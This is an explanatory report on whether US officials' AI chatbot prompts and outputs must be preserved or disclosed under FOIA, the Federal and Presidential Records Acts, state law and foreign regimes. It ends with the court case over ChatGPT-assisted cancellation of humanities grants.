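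A conversation can also be a federal record and still be unavailable under FOIA. If someone deleted the exchange behind the director's online benefits form before a FOIA request arrived, the agency may have broken the Federal Records Act but, as in *Kissinger*, it would have nothing to release.

The two laws also differ in who decides what counts as a record. Agencies determine which of their materials are federal records, but in a FOIA lawsuit the judge decides afresh whether the material is an agency record, and the agency has to prove that it is not.

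### The browser-history case

As of September 2026, no published decision had applied FOIA to an official's chatbot conversations. The closest precedent may be Judge Rao's opinion in *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021). Cause of Action, a transparency group, had requested about six months of the web browsing history of four officials, including Mick Mulvaney, then the budget director, and Sonny Perdue, then the agriculture secretary.

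The agencies conceded creating the histories, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the agencies controlled them. Rao looked at what the agencies had done and gave little weight to what they could have done.

The Agriculture Department had not changed Google Chrome's 90-day retention period for browsing histories and had extended Internet Explorer's from 20 days to 45. Its employees could delete their histories earlier in every browser except Internet Explorer. The budget office also let employees delete their histories without permission. Both agencies carried out routine maintenance that could erase the histories, without first trying to save them.

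The agencies also limited access to conversation histories. Budget office staff could see a colleague's history only at that person's workstation, with the person's help, or with the general counsel's approval for an investigation. The Agriculture Department looked at histories only when it suspected misconduct or an employee asked for technical help.

Above all, neither agency had used the officials' histories. The trial judge thought that three of the four factors favored Cause of Action but that this lack of use outweighed them. The appeals court found that the agencies' retention and access policies also counted against control, and it held that the histories were not agency records.

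### How similar is a chat history?

A chat history has some of the same features. Software often saves it automatically, the user may be able to delete it, and she may keep it only to find something again. If an agency lets its staff clear their chats whenever they like and never looks at them, it could make much the same argument as the two agencies.

But a chat history contains what the employee wrote and the answers she received, while a browsing history records which pages someone visited. Rao doubted whether the agencies had "created" the browsing histories, since the browser generated them. That doubt doesn't apply to prompts, which employees write themselves.

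It is also easier to show that an agency used the contents of a chat, since an official may paste an answer into a report or ask for an analysis and follow it. An August 2026 article in the National Law Review suggests that this kind of use could make a conversation an agency record, and that the case is strongest for enterprise accounts where the agency sets retention rules and can export the text.

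The case is harder when an official acts on an AI's answer without telling anyone. Under the National Archives' test, her reliance on the answer weighs toward a federal record. But Rao held that the agencies didn't have to rule out the officials' own use of their histories, because courts mainly look for use by employees other than the author. The court cited an earlier case in which appointment calendars were not agency records even though their creators had used them.

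The requester could reply that the official did not write the answer and only read what a company's model had generated, much as she might read a consultant's report. This argument is weaker for her prompt, which she did write, so a court could conceivably treat the prompt and the answer differently. That would be a strange result, because the answer may make little sense without the prompt.

*Cause of Action* also gives agencies a reason to control chats loosely. An agency that reads the National Archives' memo generously and tells staff they may clear most chats at will as non-records also creates evidence that it doesn't control those chats for FOIA purposes. But according to the Department of Justice's *Agency Records vs. Personal Records*, the D.C. Circuit has held that a document created within an agency isn't personal merely because its author is free to throw it away.

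### Conversations in personal accounts and on company servers

An official can't avoid FOIA just by using a personal account for work. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), the D.C. Circuit considered work emails that the head of the White House science office kept in a private account. The court rejected the argument that their location alone put them beyond FOIA. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the case requires an official who calls documents personal to hold them as her own under a claim of right.

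The same reasoning could cover work an official does in her own ChatGPT account, though the agency would need her help to find it. A requester would also need more evidence that the work was used than with the emails, which had at least reached another person.

If only the AI company has the text, the government's best precedent is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). Private doctors had used federal grants to study diabetes treatments, and the agency that funded them had a right to obtain their data but had not exercised that right. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, because FOIA doesn't require an agency to get documents it never acquired.

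*Forsham* limits how much the right to export data under GSA's new contract clause helps FOIA requesters. An agency that could download its employees' conversations, but never has, could argue that it is in the same position as the agency in *Forsham*. The D.C. Circuit similarly ruled in *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011) against a requester who wanted documents that the agency could have consulted but that nobody there had read.

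*Burka* is the best precedent for a requester. A contractor held computer tapes of survey data on smoking, and the government argued that they were not agency records because its employees had neither made them nor kept them on its property. Wald found that the agency had "constructive control", meaning control without physical possession. The agency had ordered the tapes, planned to take them when the project ended, barred the contractor from releasing them, and relied on the data in articles and policies.

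An enterprise chatbot account falls between these cases. Under GSA's clause, the government owns the prompts and answers and restricts what the company may do with them, which resembles *Burka*. But an agency doesn't supervise the writing of each answer the way the agency in *Burka* supervised the survey. A requester would have a much stronger case for conversations that officials relied on.

An AI company's own usage logs are less likely to be agency records. FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA* describes a dispute over records held by Verizon, in which it mattered that the agency had not extensively supervised how Verizon produced and managed them. Logs that an AI company keeps for its own purposes are much like a phone company's records.

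FOIA also covers information that a contractor maintains for an agency for the purposes of records management. That probably doesn't include chats stored under an ordinary chatbot subscription, which an agency buys to get answers. But if the agency pays another company to archive its chats, the archive seems to be just what Congress meant to cover.

### What requesters have asked for and received

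People were requesting officials' AI prompts well before the National Archives issued its memo. Law Street Media's *FOIA Requesters Probe Trump Administration AI Moves* described a request that Michael Keller of The New York Times sent to the Treasury Department. He asked for every transcript of chats between any generative AI system and a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

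Democracy Forward, the legal group that obtained the State Department's Signal screenshots, has sued over such requests, starting with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the State Department in June 2025. The group's *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* described requests about AI's role in proposing regulations for repeal, monitoring student visa holders and assessing federal workers.

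The group filed a second suit that October against HUD, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Office of Management and Budget. OPM had proposed a rule on the job protections of some civil servants and received public comments on it. Democracy Forward's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025) quotes the group's request for all "searches, prompts, instructions, queries, or inputs" that OPM had given to AI tools to review those comments, and for everything the tools produced. The group also asked GSA for AI-generated reports, such as lists of regulations that a tool had flagged for deletion.

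The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Answer* (2026), filed in January jointly with the other three agencies, admits that none of the four had decided the requests when Democracy Forward sued. It raises eight defenses, including that FOIA exempts some of the material and that the requests may be too burdensome or vague.

None of the eight expressly argues that prompts and outputs are not agency records. That is slightly encouraging for requesters, but the agencies haven't conceded the point. They denied improperly withholding anything, reserved the right to add defenses, and may not yet have searched for the prompts.

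No ruling on that question appears to have followed. Written by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg for the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) relayed a Wired report that HUD and DOGE had refused to give Democracy Forward the prompts and responses behind certain policies. HUD cited the exemption for internal deliberations.

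Agencies have released some documents about AI, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. The Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed using AI to find guidance documents to repeal. GSA released a guide that encouraged agencies to use AI in reviewing their policies. HUD released an email about spreadsheets in which a "system" had marked regulations for full or partial elimination.

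Democracy Forward infers that the system involved AI because the email turned up in a search for AI-related documents. The inference is plausible, but the email doesn't show what anyone asked the system to do. The group was still waiting for a meaningful response to most of its requests, and none of the releases it describes is a transcript of an official's conversation with a chatbot.

Zansberg argues that prompts and outputs used for public business should generally be agency records, and that the public should also have access to the algorithms and data behind the answers. The cases offer good support for the first claim if officials used the text. The second is much harder to reconcile with *Forsham*, because an agency that subscribes to a commercial chatbot normally never obtains the model's training data.

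### The exemption for internal deliberations

Even if a chat is an agency record, the agency can withhold it if one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. The most important for chatbots is probably Exemption 5, which covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the agency's opponent in a lawsuit couldn't ordinarily obtain. It protects lawyers' advice, material prepared for lawsuits, and the deliberative process, meaning the opinions and recommendations officials exchange before they reach a decision.

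In the director's exchange about the benefits form, the chatbot gave its argument for going online before the director chose that policy, so the agency could call the exchange part of its deliberations. Clearer evidence that the director relied on the answer makes it easier to prove that the text is an agency record, but it also helps the agency claim the exemption.

The exemption has limits:

- Facts that the agency can separate from the advice generally have to be released.
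- If the agency formally adopts the chatbot's reasoning as its own explanation for the policy, the exemption no longer protects that reasoning.
- The agency must reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

It is also unsettled whether a conversation with a company's software is a memo "within" an agency. The government would probably compare it to an official's private notes or a draft. A requester could argue that the privilege exists so that officials will be candid with one another, and that a chatbot will answer the same way with or without it. But an official may be less willing to ask a chatbot a basic question or test a bad idea if she expects the conversation to become public.

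The exemption fits AI agents less well. If a benefits office lets an agent close cases by itself, the agent's stated reason for closing a case may be the government's only reason. That reason would be hard to describe as advice to a later decision-maker, because no person made a later decision.

### When a lawsuit requires an agency to keep chats

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the National Archives' memo doesn't address, generally let each side in a lawsuit demand information that is relevant to a claim or defense, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. This applies whether or not the information is a federal record, so a personal file that an employee was once free to throw away may later be important evidence.

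The discovery rules cover documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and many courts treat a legal right to obtain a document as control. An agency's right to export its chats from an AI company could therefore matter more in discovery than under FOIA. *Forsham* held that an unused right to obtain data did not make the data agency records under FOIA, but a judge overseeing discovery might order the agency to export the chats.

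The duty to preserve begins when the agency reasonably expects litigation, which may be before anyone sues. Suppose an applicant's lawyer complains to the benefits office that its AI agent ignored a birth certificate and closed the applicant's case. The office should then suspend any automatic deletion of the agent's log (a "litigation hold"), even if it had classified the log as a non-record.

Rule 37(e) applies to electronic information lost after that point because the agency failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, if the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order only what is necessary to make up for the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost text was unfavorable, require a finding that the agency intended to deprive its opponent of the information. An office that forgot to turn off a 30-day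 deletion timer would probably avoid these penalties.

Courts have begun to treat chat logs as ordinary evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. News organizations suing the company for copyright infringement wanted to examine the logs. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed.

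Agencies can't rely on such an order to preserve their AI conversations. OpenAI said the 2025 order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to organizations, and its duty to keep the other logs ended that September.

A second ruling, *United States v. Heppner* (2026), concerned privilege. Judge Jed Rakoff held that a criminal defendant couldn't keep his exchanges with Claude from prosecutors, even though he had used them to prepare his defense and later gave them to his lawyers. Claude is not a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and Anthropic's terms gave him little reason to expect confidentiality. An agency lawyer who uses an approved government account would have a stronger claim to privilege, but an official who asks a chatbot for legal advice on her own may not.

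The government can also assert the deliberative privilege in a lawsuit, but it is weaker there. A judge can override it if the other side's need for the evidence is great enough, whereas a FOIA requester's need makes no difference.

Discovery isn't available in every case against an agency. When someone challenges a regulation or a similar decision, the court normally reviews only the file the agency compiled, and the agency usually leaves out its internal deliberations. Chats are more likely to emerge in disputes over employment, contracts or constitutional rights, as they did in the lawsuit over canceled humanities grants.

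### Too few people to answer the requests

Most people who want to see an official's prompts have no lawsuit through which to demand them, so they depend on agencies' FOIA offices. The FOIA Advisory Committee, which has members from inside and outside government, concluded that FOIA staff "are drowning". According to its *Report to the Acting Archivist of the United States* (2026), a final draft from July, agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year.

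Across 25 large agencies, the number of full-time FOIA staff fell by 16 percent in a year while backlogs grew by 27 percent. The Department of Education lost 54 percent of its FOIA staff, the Treasury 39 percent and Veterans Affairs 36 percent. The committee put the number of overdue requests at more than 267,000, a figure from a report on the 2024 fiscal year. Backlogs across all agencies also rose by 27 percent, which would bring the total to about 340,000.

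Delay particularly harms requests for chats, because an account may automatically delete them in the meantime. GSA took two months just to acknowledge Democracy Forward's request for AI outputs. A requester who knows roughly which conversations she wants has good reason to ask the agency explicitly to preserve them.

AI may also be adding to the queue of FOIA requests. The FOIA Advisory Committee noted reports of a surge in requests written with AI. FOIA staff also told the committee that they would like AI tools to help with redaction.

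The committee suggested that Congress consider clarifying what a "record" is under FOIA, because the law doesn't specify where one record ends and the next begins. This suggestion isn't one of the committee's 11 formal recommendations, and such a clarification wouldn't necessarily settle whether a chat is an *agency* record.

Whether a conversation counts as one record or several matters for long chats that cover several subjects. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2016 that once an agency identifies a record as responsive to a request, it can't black out parts merely because they are off topic. If the whole conversation is one record, a requester who asks about an enforcement strategy could also receive the official's questions about acronyms and awkward emails, unless an exemption covers them. If each prompt and answer is a separate record, the agency could release only the exchanges about enforcement,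 and the requester might not see an earlier instruction that shaped them.

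## What rules do the Army, the White House, US states and other countries apply?

A requester can obtain only the conversations that still exist, so it matters whether an office keeps or deletes chats by default. An office can keep every conversation until someone shows that it is unimportant, or let conversations disappear unless someone shows that they matter. The National Archives leans toward the second approach. Under its memo, a prompt that nobody saves, shares or relies on is probably not a federal record, and an agency can discard it without permission. Other offices use different defaults, and two of them, the Army and the Washington State Archives, issued their rules before the memo came out.

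### The Army keeps first and sorts later

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information Act* (2025) on 26 August 2025, about a year before the National Archives sent its memo. The Army posted the document on its official publishing site, according to ExecutiveGov. The policy requires the people responsible for the Army's AI systems and applications, whom Garciga calls "owners", to make sure that everything users type and everything the AI produces in reply is "retained as official records". They must also capture each iteration and any feedback.

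He warned that the features that make AI fast can also help people get around records rules and FOIA "on a large scale".

His more detailed instructions are hard to reconcile with the rule that every interaction is an official record, because they require owners to decide which material qualifies. Owners must flag and store prompts and AI content as "potential records", then identify which parts of an exchange are official records, based on content, context and purpose, and document their reasons.

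One way to reconcile the instructions is to read "retained as official records" as describing how the system should treat the text at first, capturing everything and protecting it like a record until someone sorts it. This seems the better reading because it gives the sorting a purpose. It also means that a revealing prompt should survive long enough for someone other than its author to judge whether it is a record. Under the National Archives' test, the official who typed the prompt often makes that judgment by closing the window, perhaps without realizing it.

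What the Army can delete depends on which reading applies. If every prompt is an official record, the Army needs a records schedule to delete even a request to fix a comma, though the schedule for short-lived records would probably cover it. If most prompts are only potential records, the Army can sort them and discard those that aren't records. Garciga set no deadline for the sorting and didn't say whether software could do it. With hundreds of thousands of potential users, the Army could capture text much faster than records staff can review it.

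The Army's approach is much stricter than the National Archives' memo but doesn't conflict with it, because the National Archives lets each agency decide according to its own "business needs and practices". Garciga's memo stays in effect until the Army replaces or rescinds it. His office must review it by 1 October each year, and in 2026 that date fell less than six weeks after the National Archives' memo. The Army could use such a review to narrow its rule, but the National Archives' guidance doesn't require it to.

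Garciga's instructions are probably weakest on personal accounts, because they make the owners of Army systems responsible for capturing conversations, and a soldier who uses a consumer chatbot on her own phone isn't using an Army system. His FOIA instructions are similarly limited. They require personnel to disclose, on request, prompts and content that they use for public business "on official government systems." For those systems he went further than the courts have, since he didn't make disclosure depend on whether anyone had read or relied on the text, although FOIA's exemptions would still apply.

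### The White House and the Presidential Records Act

The National Archives' memo doesn't cover the president, the vice president or their closest staff, whose records fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. For some 200 years presidents decided for themselves what to do with their papers, until disputes with Richard Nixon prompted Congress to act, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The law gave the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of future presidents' records (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*). The White House must preserve the records and hand them to the National Archives when the president leaves office, and some later become public.

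The Presidential Records Act covers material that the president and his staff create or receive as part of their official duties, except personal records. Unlike the Federal Records Act, it doesn't require that the material be worth preserving. A White House adviser's prompt about official business is therefore much more likely to be a record than the same prompt from an official at an ordinary agency, and the White House has to keep it by default.

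Whether the White House must obey the Presidential Records Act is now in dispute. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that the Act is unconstitutional. It argued that Congress had no power to pass the Act and that the Act strengthens Congress at the expense of the president's independence. The executive branch customarily treats the office's conclusions as binding.

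The next day David Warrington, the White House counsel, told staff to keep preserving their records anyway. He asked them to save "any material related to the performance of their duties", including physical documents and work emails from official accounts, Sneed reported in *White House tells court it's preserving presidential records*. Staff could discard text messages that were gossip or "workplace minutiae", but had to save a message if it was the only record of a decision or government action, or if it contained unique information. Warrington didn't address what Trump or Vice President JD Vance should keep, or whether the White House would eventually give its records to the National Archives.

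A chatbot conversation could fall under either of Warrington's rules. Under the rule for material related to someone's duties, staff should keep it. Under the rule for text messages, they have to keep it only if it contains something they can't find elsewhere. The text message rule would still protect many of the most revealing conversations, because an adviser who works out a recommendation with a chatbot may leave no other record of her reasoning. But it would rely on the adviser to recognize that no other record exists, which she may not want to do.

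Historians, press-freedom advocates and watchdog groups sued. On 20 May 2026, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *American Historical Association v. Trump* that the Presidential Records Act is likely constitutional. He ordered White House staff to follow it, including for documents on personal devices, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026).

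Warrington's memo did not reassure Bates, who found a "substantial risk" that officials were failing to preserve records adequately or soon would be. The Justice Department had argued that the historians faced no imminent harm because the White House's policy was "consistent" with the Act.

His order took effect on 26 May. It covers the White House Office, the National Security Council, the US DOGE Service and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). It also covers Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but not Trump or Vance personally, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*.

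The administration appealed. It argues that keeping so many records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked for the National Security Council under George W. Bush, thinks the Act is too broad, but told KJZZ that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law. John Bellinger, the council's legal adviser under Bush, said in effect that presidents need their predecessors' papers. Bush's staff sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers to learn what he and foreign leaders had told each other, and a written document was often the only record.

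Former archivists, national security officials and members of Congress also supported the challengers in three briefs, described in American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 16 October. Its judges pressed the administration's lawyer on where the president's authority over his work documents would end, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December, and the case could still go to the Supreme Court.

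If the administration wins, Warrington's memo would be the main protection for White House staff's AI conversations, and the White House could change it at any time.

### President Trump's reported use of Grok

In a letter to Trump in late October 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, applied the Presidential Records Act to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. MeriTalk dates the letter 28 October, while FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reported that they sent it on Thursday, which was the 29th.

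They were responding to a TIME article about a meeting between Trump and Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. Trump reportedly "spent hours" talking to Grok and asked how Venezuelans might react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. The following month he ordered the military to capture Maduro.

Raskin and Garcia told Trump that his and his staff's prompts, and the answers to them, "plainly fall within the definition of presidential records". They asked whether the White House keeps its chatbot conversations, including any on commercial platforms outside its own records systems. They also asked whether AI companies can keep what staff type or use it for training, and whether the White House had already failed to preserve any official records. They requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Both are ranking members, the most senior minority-party members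 of their committees, so they couldn't issue a subpoena on their own if the White House declined.

If TIME's account is accurate, their reading of the Act is persuasive. A president who asks about the consequences of a military operation is carrying out his official duties, and the Act doesn't require anyone to show that the answer influenced him. If an agency official asked Grok the same question, whether the exchange was a federal record could depend on whether the answer influenced her.

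The conversation may be harder to obtain than to classify. If Trump talked to Grok on Musk's phone or through Musk's account, Musk or his company might have the only log. Raskin and Garcia describe Musk as a former adviser, so he may not be among the advisers Bates's order covers. The order doesn't bind Trump, and Bates issued it about five months after the meeting.

### Washington State calls most AI conversations public records

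The Washington State Archives issued guidance on chatbots two years before the National Archives did. In *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024), it advised state and local agencies that an exchange with generative AI, including both the input and the output, is a public record if it relates to public business. This applies even if the employee doesn't save the exchange or show it to anyone.

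But an agency doesn't have to keep every public record for long. The Washington State Archives' companion sheet, *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024), sets no single retention period, because the period depends on a record's content and function. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington, notes that the state doesn't yet have a retention schedule specifically for AI records.

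Agencies therefore look for the closest existing schedule. For prompts by themselves, MRSC suggests the schedule for web browsing histories, which local governments can destroy once they no longer need them. The state archivists also allow agencies to file a chat that served as a sounding board under "Brainstorming and Collaborating", a category for short-lived records, according to the law firm Schwabe's *Navigating the Digital Tide*. When an employee uses the AI's answer, the agency has to consider what the answer says and what it was for.

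Washington State may keep little more than a federal agency that follows the National Archives' memo. The employee who explored white-paper topics and then changed her assignment could delete her chat under both systems. In Washington, though, the chat would be a public record until she deleted it, so someone could request it before then. A reporter at the public radio station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations by requesting them. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, held that the browsing histories in *Cause of Action* were not agency records.

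### Pennsylvania and Kentucky let agencies withhold many chats

Pennsylvania's ruling concerns public access to AI conversations, not how long agencies must keep them. In 2025 the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the chats were working papers for employees' own use and "internal, predecisional deliberations". WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that the state's independent Office of Open Records, which decides appeals against such refusals, largely agreed in February 2026.

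Melissa Melewsky, a media lawyer at the Pennsylvania NewsMedia Association, said each chat is "presumptively public" unless the agency proves that an exemption applies. She also said that a policy or press release written by an official with AI is public. The agency can therefore withhold the drafting conversation if an exemption applies, but not the finished document.

WITF did receive one log. An employee had asked ChatGPT to summarize an article about reforming local land-use rules, and then asked whether similar reforms had succeeded in other states. ChatGPT gave a glowing account of reforms in California, Oregon and Washington. The governor's new housing plan used similar language about restrictive zoning and parking requirements.

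Shapiro's administration said the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". That may well be true, since housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms. Reporters had reason to ask only because of the log.

The state's AI policy strengthens the case for withholding chats because it allows employees to use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. If employees follow the policy, an agency can describe most of their chats as preliminary.

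The Kentucky Attorney General's office had accepted a similar argument in November 2025, when it upheld Louisville's refusal to release its employees' ChatGPT logs. The office compared prompts to "initial notes kicking off the drafting process", as Brummett (2026) explains in *"Preliminary" by Policy?*. It reasoned that the answers were also preliminary because the city required employees to review and edit them before they became a finished product. In a footnote to its decision, *25-ORD-365*, the office cautioned that a ChatGPT output could still be a record of final action in another case.

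Brummett says agencies that want to release only finished documents should require human review and define AI use as help with drafting. He considers the Kentucky decision sound.

The city's policy doesn't show whether employees followed it. If someone pastes ChatGPT's answer straight into a letter, the answer is the final text, whatever the policy requires. A requester would usually need the log to prove this, and the city can withhold it.

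### Australia decides by risk

The National Archives of Australia defines records broadly, as the US government does. Its guidance, *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, classes any AI-generated content that an Australian government agency creates or receives as a "Commonwealth record" under the Archives Act 1983. Agencies can still destroy much of it under "normal administrative practice", a standing permission to discard low-value material they no longer need. For example, once an agency has filed the accepted minutes of a routine, low-level meeting, it can delete the draft transcript that Microsoft's Copilot produced.

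Agencies generally don't have to keep prompts. The main exceptions depend on how important the work is and how much the AI contributed to it. An agency should keep an AI answer if it relies on the answer to support a decision, or if the answer contributes significantly to a high-value or sensitive document. It may then need to keep the prompt too, as evidence of how the AI produced the answer.

If the director who moved a benefits form online after reading a chatbot's answer had worked for an Australian agency, the agency would probably have to keep the answer as supporting research. It would have to judge whether to keep the prompt too, and the importance of the policy is a good reason to do so.

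Australian archivists give more guidance than their American counterparts on systems that make decisions themselves. They say an agency should keep more supporting records as it relies more on AI to make decisions. It has to capture the system's individual decisions or recommendations and document, as far as possible, how the system reached them. A benefits office whose AI agent closes cases would therefore need to plan for records of each closed case, possibly including the prompts and documents the agent used, rather than only a general description of the system.

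Two other pieces of Australian advice have no equivalent in the US memo:

- If an agency accepts AI content as a final record without checking it, it should label the record as AI-generated. An unreviewed meeting transcript, for instance, should carry a note that nobody has confirmed its content.
- If an agency can't keep the prompts and inputs that its own risk assessment calls for, it may need to consider whether AI is appropriate for the task.

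The second of these is especially useful before an agency buys a system, because the agency can still choose a different product or insist on better logs. It helps less with an employee's everyday chats, because someone has to recognize that a conversation is important before its author deletes it as routine. The archivists leave agencies to work out how to do that.

### The United Kingdom released a minister's prompts

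In 2025 New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology minister. He had asked for a draft speech, explanations of complex policy and suggestions for podcasts he should appear on. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts*, an essay reposted on the personal website johansen.se, attributes the release to his use of a government device.

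British law covers any information that a public body holds, unless an exemption applies, so even a prompt asking for podcast suggestions could be released. New Scientist didn't have to deal with the American question of whether the government had used or relied on the prompts enough to make them an agency's records.

The device may have mattered mainly because it made the prompts easier to find. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the law, says in its guidance that information in private email, WhatsApp or Signal is also open to requests if it relates to a public authority's business. The same reasoning seems to cover a minister who uses a personal ChatGPT account for government work.

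Kyle's case shows that a minister's prompts can be made public, but a right to request information a department holds doesn't by itself require the department to keep it. The essay makes a similar point about Google searches, which departments don't routinely store. It also argues that officials need some privacy to explore ideas without expecting every query to become news.

### How the defaults compare

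Most of these rules would favor keeping the exchange that led the director to choose an online form. But if nobody recognized its importance at the time, whether it survived would probably depend on which rules applied. An Army system should still have the text when someone looks for it. An employee in Washington State or Australia could mistake it for routine brainstorming and delete it, and one at a US civilian agency might never have saved it.

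| Office | Who decides | What is kept by default | Do prompts count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under the National Archives' memo | Each agency | Little, unless someone saves, shares or uses it | Sometimes, depending mainly on use |
| US Army | System and application owners, with records staff | All interactions on Army AI systems, at least until someone sorts them | Yes, at least as potential records |
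| White House | The president and his staff, under a law whose validity is in dispute | Material from official duties | Very likely, if they concern official duties |
| Washington State | Each agency, using state retention schedules | Records with lasting value; prompts alone can usually go | Yes, if they relate to public business |
| Pennsylvania | Each agency, then the Office of Open Records on appeal | Not addressed; the ruling is about disclosure | Yes, but many are exempt from release |
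| Australia | Each agency, according to risk | Important outputs; most prompts can go | Yes, but agencies rarely have to keep them |
| United Kingdom | The public body that receives the request | Not addressed; the law covers what the body still holds | Yes, if the body holds them and no exemption applies |

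## Does the guidance leave important decisions without a trail?

Under the National Archives' approach, agencies can discard most prompts that nobody saves, shares or relies on. How much the public loses depends on what those prompts would have revealed. Outsiders have obtained officials' conversations with AI in a lawsuit over canceled humanities grants and through records requests to cities in Washington State.

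### How ChatGPT helped to cancel humanities grants

In early April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and research institutions. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructed how officials chose which grants to cancel.

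The endowment's staff first rated grants from the Biden years "low," "medium," "high" or "N/A" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding. Two members of the cost-cutting team DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had previously worked in government or reviewed humanities projects.

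Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no. He didn't define DEI and admitted that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood the term.

ChatGPT flagged a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses because it offered insight into "Jewish thought". It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that summarized the project and ended in "#DEI". It flagged a plan to digitize old books that have movable flaps, citing "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

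Fox put these answers and the staff's ratings into lists that gave a short "DEI Rationale" for each grant. DOGE presented the lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. McDonald later testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept.

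DOGE sent the termination letters from outside the endowment's official email channels, with McDonald's name typed as the signature. The version McMahon quotes told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a grantee who had only the letter couldn't have known how officials picked her project to cut.

### What the prompts proved in court

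The government first gave McMahon 27 documents as the full file behind the decision, but none explained how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 she ordered it to produce more, including material from DOGE, and it handed over about 3,700 further documents. It withheld 96 as privileged, and McMahon ordered it to produce those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The new evidence revealed that Fox had used ChatGPT. The prompts and answers had survived in a spreadsheet with more than 1,100 rows.

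The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the final decision. According to Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, it also argued that the exchange with ChatGPT merely provided "context" and didn't taint the terminations. McMahon disagreed, holding that ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

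She ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment by penalizing disfavored viewpoints and denied equal protection by singling out grants for their connection to race, religion, sex and similar traits. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Her order requires the government to rescind the terminations.

Ascher calls a "smoking gun" like this exchange extremely rare in constitutional cases. In one answer, ChatGPT's only rationale was that a book "explores a Black-led project". Lawyers normally have to infer a discriminatory motive from much less direct evidence.

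But the grantees had other evidence. Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and emails and testimony showed who had made the decisions. In July 2025, before she knew ChatGPT had been used, McMahon found that the grantees would probably win their First Amendment claim. The later evidence probably mattered more to the other two claims. In July the grantees hadn't shown that they were likely to prove DOGE lacked authority, and they added the equal protection claim only after seeing the new documents.

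Ascher also goes further than the opinion when he writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs "wholesale" as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations. The final lists also drew on the staff's ratings. DOGE spared so few grants that it may have intended to cancel nearly all of them, whatever ChatGPT answered. In that case, the prompts are better evidence of how officials justified the terminations than of how they decided on them.

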